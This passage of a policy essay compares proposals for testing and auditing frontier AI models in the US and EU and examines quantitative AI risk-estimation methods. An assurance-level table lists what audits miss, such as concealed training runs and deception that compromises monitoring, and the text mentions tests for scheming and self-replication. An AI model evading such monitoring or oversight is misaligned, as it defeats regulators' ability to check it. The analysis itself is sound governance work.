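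| California's recommendations (18 November 2026) | The state sets standards and licensed bodies turn them into tests | Licensed bodies | Findings go to the state, which could order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Jacobs-Maloy-Beyer outline (19 November 2026) | Not specified in the sponsors' announcement | An outside checker, not identified | Civil penalties for violations and emergency power to stop a model |

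### The Department of Energy and CAISI

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer above a computing threshold to submit its models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that stayed out of the programme could not deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum score, so a developer that took part could comply even if its model did badly.

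The senators wanted the tests to inform permanent rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the plan would analyse the test results on matters such as weaponisation, self-replication and scheming, and use them to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomed the deadline in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because it would bring Congress back to the subject.

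It makes sense to test first and write standards later when nobody knows which standards would work. Florida's commission started with decades of storm records, while the Department of Energy would use the tests to start building its own record. But in the meantime, officials might learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market.

Other proposals would give the testing to CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have written CAISI into law. A director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would have overseen evaluations of American and competing systems (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This would make CAISI harder for a later administration to abolish, but would not by itself force any developer to submit a model.

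On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

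Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined this plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She concluded that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in practice a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule. She found that workable for most risks, but it is the weakest part of the design for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit undoes the harm.

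Her objection to the deadline is even stronger. Suppose the law allows 45 days and CAISI can evaluate two models at a time. If five developers submit models in the same month, some will be released before their evaluations are finished, and this will happen most often when developers are releasing new models fastest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The law would also have to start the 45 days only when CAISI has everything it needs, or a developer could gain by delaying access.

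OpenAI responds that CAISI should not get the duty until it has the capacity. That is a sensible way to build an agency, but OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do that quickly while the evaluation methods take years, leaving a gap between the end of the state laws and the start of a working federal system. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until CAISI has completed its first evaluations.

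The state would also share the choice of methods with developers. Under the blueprint, CAISI would work with them on its methods, including measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed way to measure that progress, and as Khan points out, whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Officials still need the companies' expertise, so she proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final decision on their wording.

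Anthropic would give the government more power. In June it proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept the blocking power in an outline of legislation published on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He would also require risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally, whereas OpenAI's test would come later, before release.

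### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes a body that would belong wholly to neither government nor industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and examines them under federal supervision. The body would write the assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

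The body would also decide which models to test. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it passed thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and updated. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, these benchmarks would catch a dangerous model that its developer trained with little computing power. But somebody has to run the benchmarks first, and a developer may not know whether the rules apply to it until after training.

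At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective and robust, a model from any country would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would judge the protocol effective, or by what measure. Without a record of disasters to check the tests against, the body might wait indefinitely, or might settle for showing that the tests give consistent results, which is easier than showing that they predict harm.

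He expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body must pay for scarce talent and a lot of computing. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, since a company that disliked its test results could not reduce its payment. He also wants the body to build its own secret tests, independently of developers, so that developers cannot train models to fit them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could go well beyond testing and coordinate a slowdown among developers.

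### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

California's new proposals would go beyond SB 813. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the proposals on 18 November. They came from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the idea of regulatory markets.

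Private bodies would still do much of the technical work. Licensed independent verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an organization that lost its independence or technical expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that officials might also assign assessors to developers. This would remove much of the assessors' reason to be lenient.

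How comparable the results would be depends on how detailed the standards are. If the state required only a test of whether a model can attack industrial control systems, one body could build a realistic replica grid and another a crude one, and their scores would not be comparable. Florida's standards are much more detailed, and even specify which storm record a modeller must use. California could reach that level by specifying the harness, the number of attempts and the assumptions about attackers, or by having its own experts examine each body's procedures before they are used.

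In an emergency, state officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

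None of this is law. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

A day after California's announcement, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bipartisan bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would impose civil penalties for violations and give the government targeted emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

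Maloy said the bill would bring in outsiders to check companies' work. That suggests developers would still prepare the assessments and outsiders would verify them, but the announcement does not specify who would choose the methods or run the tests. The three sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so the bill could resemble either the FRONTIER Act or a state testing programme.

### Whether the state could find the staff

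A common objection to having the state set the methods or run the tests is that governments lack the specialist staff. CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for specialists, and hiring laws modelled on those for the federal semiconductor programme would speed up recruitment but would not close the pay gap. Khan estimates that the House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. She thinks expert staff and classified computing facilities would strain that budget more than the computation needed for tests.

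She replies that the United States has only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government team to visit. Private assessors make sense when there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as with FedRAMP, the federal programme that relies on outside firms to check the security of cloud services.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, supports her. If each of the five developers submits four models a year, there are 20 evaluations to do. If each evaluation takes a team six weeks, a team that works 45 weeks a year can do seven. Three teams would then be enough if the models arrived evenly, and five if all the developers submitted a model at once. Five teams of 20 specialists, at $500,000 a person, would cost $50 million a year, half the budget.

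The conclusion depends on the number of models. If the law also covered internal models and significant updates, each developer might submit 20 a year. The state would then need about 15 teams, costing $150 million. Khan acknowledges this and considers a mix of government and private assessment reasonable if the volume grows. Officials could keep the tests that need classified information, such as those on biological weapons, and license outside firms for the rest. Even then, the intelligence agencies would have to agree on clearances and ways of sharing data that do not yet exist in usable form.

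Private assessors would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the state, so the shortage is also a weaker objection to state testing than it first appears. Fathom estimates that only a handful of bodies could qualify under SB 813, which suggests the same scarcity. Private firms may pay more, but five competing firms would each have to build a replica power grid, while a single public laboratory would need to build only one.

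Government testers would have no clients to please, but they could face political pressure. A CAISI director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would answer to an administration that may want American companies to release models quickly, and AP reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. A developer could not choose its examiner, but it could lobby the examiner's superiors. Florida reduces this danger by spreading the decision among commissioners from government, industry and universities, who vote under published standards. Congress could give CAISI a similar board and require it to publish its findings before any political appointee could change them.

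## Leaving the methods to developers and auditors

A government can also require developers to assess catastrophic risk and disclose how they did it, while letting them and their auditors choose the methods. The American state laws work this way, and the European Union's rules mostly do too.

Supporters of this approach argue that the science is too young for a regulator to pick a method, and that approval would make a poor method slower to replace. Suppose a university team publishes a better harness, and models using it break into replica grids twice as often. An assessor bound to an approved method would have to keep using the old harness until the regulator approved a new version of the method. A developer with a general duty to use the best available method and disclose its choice would have to adopt the new harness or explain publicly why it hadn't, so the legal standard would rise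 without a rule change.

Developers also know their own systems best. They hold the training records, unreleased versions and misuse logs, which outsiders have to request. The breach of Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, where a regulator would have had little reason to look.

But that knowledge covers only part of a risk estimate. In the formula for the power grid, a developer is in a good position to estimate *s*, the share of attempts its safeguards stop, and has the best evidence on *p₁*, the chance of success with the model. It has no special knowledge of *N*, the number of attempts criminals will make, or of *p₀*, their chance of success without the model. Intelligence agencies and grid operators probably know more about both. A developer with a model to sell also benefits from optimistic estimates of all four quantities.

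Another problem with the argument about the best available method is that the American state laws only require developers to publish an approach and keep to it. Europe's code of practice comes much closer to requiring the best available method.

### What Illinois requires

In May 2026, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 to pass SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's annual audit as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York.

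The audit applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. As under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up with no sales would be exempt from the audit, however much it had spent.

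From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased models;
- the risks from models it uses internally.

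The Act requires a company to describe its approach, but it sets no threshold, specifies no test and does not require an estimate of probability. The framework must cover how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the company decides what to take from them.

The company must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks. That section also requires the company to publish a report with each new model and to send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

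The ban could lead an auditor to judge the substance of a risk assessment. If a developer announces that its model poses little danger to power grids, the auditor has to judge that danger to tell whether the statement is misleading. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a higher estimate by the auditor would not be enough to show a violation.

An Illinois auditor needs no licence or registration and can use any method that fits the Act's general terms. It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

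Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards, but AI auditors have much less to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". Until someone writes more detailed standards, each auditor will largely decide what the requirement means.

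The developer must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test the model. An auditor could therefore confirm from the log that the developer ran the break-in test on the promised date, without running any attacks itself.

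In the signed report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose its conflicts of interest and methodology, which lets other experts criticise a method that no official approved. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, but the audit provisions give officials no right to the unredacted report.

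The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report a serious incident and failing to follow one's own framework. A developer does not commit any of these violations by adopting a poor framework and following it.

### California and New York

DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar except for the Illinois audit. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also require large developers to publish frameworks. The frameworks must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and with each new model the developer must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Neither law requires developers to hire outside evaluators, so a developer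 could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* likewise finds nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in either law. Advocates had pushed for audits, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither state adopted them.

All three states let a developer comply with a designated federal regime instead of some or all of the state's rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that only Illinois requires the federal regime to include independent audits. So unless Congress overrides the state law, a developer cannot avoid the Illinois audit by complying with a federal rule that requires only disclosure.

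### The European Union's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the American threshold, is capable enough to qualify. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

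The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while one that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must do so by other means.

Unlike the American state laws, the code requires a signatory to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The signatory may express the result as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and euros. In the power-grid example, a developer could report 0.008 incidents a year or call the risk "unlikely, with high impact". The second answer would be much harder to check. The developer also sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, but it must justify them.

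The code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology, a higher standard than ordinary best practice. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. This standard is close to the duty that supporters of flexibility have in mind, and it can become stricter as the field advances. It is easier to apply to evaluations than to risk estimates. Engineers can often show that a model performs better with one harness than another, but nobody can yet show which method of estimating the number of attackers is at the forefront.

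Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, as well as testing it themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. They may also skip it if they searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

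A qualified evaluator under the code has expertise in the particular risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and agrees to keep commercial secrets. No official licenses evaluators, so the developer initially judges who qualifies. The evaluator only tests the model, and the developer then uses the results to estimate the risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. European developers therefore choose their methods knowing that a public authority may repeat the work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million,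 several hundred times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

### The federal compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would require a compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois audit and repeats much of its wording. It would also cover some companies that Illinois leaves out, such as a developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years.

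Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the federal auditor would check only whether the developer complied with its own framework, whereas an Illinois auditor also checks the developer's reports and public statements. But the federal auditor would have better access, because it would be entitled to see personnel and systems as well as documents. It could question the engineer who ran the break-in test and probably repeat the test.

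The federal regulator would also learn more than Illinois officials. The bill requires developers to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of any required publications they redact, apparently including the audit report. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

The most useful difference is that the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and then review them at least once a year. These are separate from the minimum requirements for licensed assessors' work. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could use them to make every large developer test with a strong harness, or could merely repeat the bill's list of topics.

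### Grading audits without prescribing methods

Brundage and colleagues propose a way for lawmakers to require a better audit without telling the auditor which tests to run. Their paper, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, defines four AI Assurance Levels. A higher level requires more time, deeper access and less reliance on the company's own claims. Auditors would follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures, and a company could not limit them to checking tests it had selected.

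| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Capabilities that need skilled prompting or tools; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, company records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, broken policies | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
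| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Possibly several million dollars a year |

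Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They are very uncertain about the costs.

The levels would help a reader interpret the phrase "passed an independent audit". A level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules, but neither auditor could rule out a hidden model. An Illinois auditor who worked only from documents would not reach even level 1, which includes the auditor's own tests.

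The cost estimates also suggest that Illinois set its penalties too low. A level 2 audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money might skip the audit once and lose little. It would still have to explain the missing report to customers, and it would risk a larger fine the next time.

A high level makes an audit's conclusion more reliable, but the conclusion may be about something unimportant. For example, an auditor could establish to level 4 that a company had kept a promise to run one poor test. The paper avoids this problem by asking auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. If a legislature adopted the levels without this wider remit, auditors would check thoroughly that companies followed their own policies, but not whether those policies were adequate.

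Brundage and colleagues also want the state to stay involved. They recommend accreditation for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards subject to final government approval. They defend freedom in how an auditor examines a company.

The White House accord is looser than any of this, and it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the external assessor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems are functioning as intended. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to develop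 standards. "As intended" appears to mean as the company intended, so the assessor need not judge whether what the company intended is sufficient.

### A weak framework, followed perfectly

In the power-grid example, a hypothetical developer commits in its framework to run one break-in test a year with a basic harness, and to add extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 70 of 100 attempts. The model succeeds in 60, so the developer records the score, adds no safeguards and releases the model. With a stronger harness, the model would have succeeded in 80.

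The existing safeguards stop half of criminals' attempts. With 20 groups trying each year, the earlier formula gives one added incident every 25 years. If the public would accept one every 100 years, it is facing four times the risk it would accept.

If an Illinois auditor found that the framework describes all ten subjects, that the developer ran the test on the promised date, and that managers consulted the result before release, it would report substantial compliance. It would have no duty to recommend anything, because it found no deviations. Under the White House accord, an outside evaluator could reach the same conclusion, since the controls worked as the company designed them.

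If next year's model scores 75, the developer can raise its threshold to 80 before the release and go ahead without extra safeguards. Illinois requires the developer to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. The next auditor will measure the developer's conduct against the new threshold.

A few rules might catch this developer. An Illinois auditor could examine its claims if it had advertised its model as safe for critical infrastructure, but a developer that published its threshold and made no such claim would run little risk of being caught. The federal bill's minimum requirements would catch it if they covered harnesses. The bill's licensed assessors, who judge adequacy, would also catch it if it were among the very largest developers. Under the European code, a basic harness would not be state of the art when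 a better one was available, and the Commission could run the stronger test itself.

A level 1 audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, might also expose the problem, because the auditor would bring its own tests. But that depends on the auditor using a harness as good as the one criminals would use.

### Whether weak frameworks would improve anyway

Supporters of flexibility can reply that a weak framework would not last, because anyone could read it, a court could use it against the developer that wrote it, and lawmakers could set minimum requirements. These pressures differ considerably in strength.

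Publishing methods works if readers can recognise weak ones. A rival's engineers might notice that 70 successes out of 100 is a lenient threshold, and an insurer might then charge more. But if the rival's own threshold is 40 on a different replica grid, an outsider cannot tell which company is stricter. Outsiders would need details such as how each grid was built and which attacks the model tried. These are among the easiest details to redact, because Illinois allows developers to withhold information to protect cybersecurity or public safety. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because much of the relevant information is legitimately secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret.

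Publication does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly. The developer that moved its threshold from 70 to 80 would have to explain the change publicly at about the time it released a model that had scored 75. Journalists and the company's own staff could infer that it had raised the threshold so the model would pass, and some executives would leave the threshold alone to avoid that embarrassment.

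The published document could matter in a lawsuit. The Illinois Act creates no new right to sue, but it leaves other law in place. After an attack, a utility could bring an ordinary negligence claim and show the court that the developer had chosen a basic harness when better ones existed. Showing that its competitors did the same would not necessarily protect the developer. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

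The utility would still have to prove that the criminals used this model and would have failed without it. A developer also cannot pay out more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, it loses no more in a pandemic that costs $100 trillion than in a disaster that costs $500 billion. Liability therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent the largest catastrophes, although it gives good reason to prevent smaller ones.

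Minimum requirements have the clearest effect, since a developer that fails to meet them breaks the law before anyone is hurt. They also look politically achievable. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois added its audit requirement less than a year after California passed SB 53. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

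This record shows that states can copy one another and add duties quickly, but not that frameworks get better as a result. The states have added publication and checking requirements, but none of the three enacted laws sets a minimum quality for the tests in a framework. Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so nobody can yet compare what developers promised before and after audits began.

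A minimum that excluded the invented developer's test would also have to be quite specific. It might require the best publicly available harness, at least 100 attempts and a threshold the developer can connect to a stated level of risk. An official would then have to decide which harness is best and whether the connection to risk is sound. Officials make the same judgements when they approve a method, but here the developer could start work without waiting for the decision.

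## Whether AI risk estimates are reliable enough to approve

Before approving the method that produced the estimate of 0.008 added incidents a year in the power-grid example, a regulator could give rival teams the same task to see whether the answer depends on who applies the method. But a method that returned 0.008 for every model would pass this test, so the regulator would also need evidence that the method measures what it claims to. For example, a model that scores higher against a replica grid should be more likely to succeed against a real one.

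The method should also include a range for each estimate and the probability that the true value lies inside it. It should be possible to check the estimates against events. If a method gives each of 100 attacks a 10% chance of success, about ten should succeed. Hurricane modellers can check their estimates this way, and banks can check theirs against trading results, but AI assessors have no past AI catastrophes to compare with their estimates.

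No current method meets all these conditions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the state of the art, which the European code requires developers to use. Several of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that builds such methods, so this criticism comes partly from within the field.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

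Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of disasters too rare to estimate from past cases. They split a disaster into smaller failures, such as a pump that won't start, which happen often enough to leave records. Then they combine the probabilities of those failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large application, the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, in 1975.

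The calculation uses two diagrams. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to its causes. Say, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, each with a 1% chance, or if their shared power supply fails, with a 0.09% chance:

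*chance that cooling fails ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0009 = 0.001*

The yearly chance of a damaged core is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. An analyst who overlooked the shared power supply would get one in ten million.

Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they can list most of the ways it can fail and look up how often its parts break. A general-purpose AI model can do harm in ways that nobody has listed, and no records show how often each step towards harm succeeds.

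*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces failure rates with structured judgement. Assessors review a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. They place each risk in a band on standard scales, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

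The method would make it harder for an assessor to skip a hazard. Jackson, Wisakanto and colleagues call it robust and defensible, but they report no trial in which separate teams graded the same model, so we don't know how much its users would disagree. Such a trial could be run without waiting for a catastrophe, so a regulator could require one before approving the method.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

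SaferAI has gone further towards actual numbers. Its models estimate the yearly harm from one type of cyberattack:

*expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

To succeed, an attacker has to get into the network, run malicious software, move between machines and so on. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the previous step worked.

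The hard part is converting a model's test score into those probabilities. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about a single step, creating and deploying malware. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed 25% of the time. They then described five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that task but none harder.

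The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Only seven experts answered every question, and opinions diverged widely. Murray and colleagues discarded answers from two people who had misread the question.

The small difference between 30% and 35% compounds over the steps of an attack. Raising a 25% chance to 30% multiplies it by 1.2, and raising it to 35% multiplies it by 1.4. If an attack has five steps and AI helps equally with each, the overall chance of success rises 2.5-fold on the lower figure and 5.4-fold on the higher.

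Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine complete models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the risk without AI from threat reports, case studies and expert review. They estimated the effect of AI using Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and those experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and reasons for every estimate.

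For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. Using the model made the project practical, but it also meant that the estimates of AI risk came from an AI model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of the time increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall came from the shape of their ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those used for the risk without AI. This removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. A regulator would have to examine the ranges behind the headline result to notice this.

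The human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chance that an attack step would succeed, differing by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large using the humans' estimates. The humans also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. One estimated a quantity at only a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

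The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. These assumptions leave out the grid formula's *s*, the share of attempts that safeguards stop, which a developer and its assessor often disagree about.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their risk models, though they think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities. An assessor who used those numbers to pass or fail an AI model today would be going against that advice.

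### Asking the experts

These methods all rely on expert judgement, so how an assessor collects it matters a great deal. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explains that in a Delphi study, experts first give estimates and reasons independently. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasoning behind outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates. Nuclear regulators used this kind of structured judgement in an assessment of five American power plants.

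SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the answers mathematically.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can decide the result. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the tenth expert puts it at one in ten. The median is one in 10,000, but the mean is about one in 100. The tenth expert might be confused, or might be the only one who has noticed something important. An approved method would at least have to specify how to combine the estimates before anyone saw them.

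Disagreement persists in larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, found that they disagreed most about the severity of extreme outcomes, which are the outcomes a law on catastrophic risk addresses. Cybercrime has enough history to base some estimates on, but misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities have much less. The study concluded that its method exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

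People also disagree about what to ask experts. In the comments on SaferAI's essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that experts would do better if someone described the model to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. They could then allow for effects that the step-by-step model omits, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses making companies improve their defences. The critic added that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, the calculation hides their disagreement.

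SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It also acknowledged that its models treat their inputs as independent and that it hadn't compared the two approaches. I think the critic is right that a missing consideration can matter more than an imprecise number. But a single figure for total damage gives a regulator nothing to inspect. The regulator could ask for both kinds of estimate and require the assessor to explain any difference between them.

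### A 300-fold range from ordinary disagreements

Even modest uncertainty about each input can produce enormous uncertainty about the total. Suppose experts agree, in an invented case, that criminals will make between 3 and 30 serious attempts on power grids in a year. Without AI, between 0.5% and 5% of attempts would succeed. A new model would multiply that success rate by between 1 and 3. Then

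*lowest expected successes = 3 × 0.005 × 1 = 0.015 a year*

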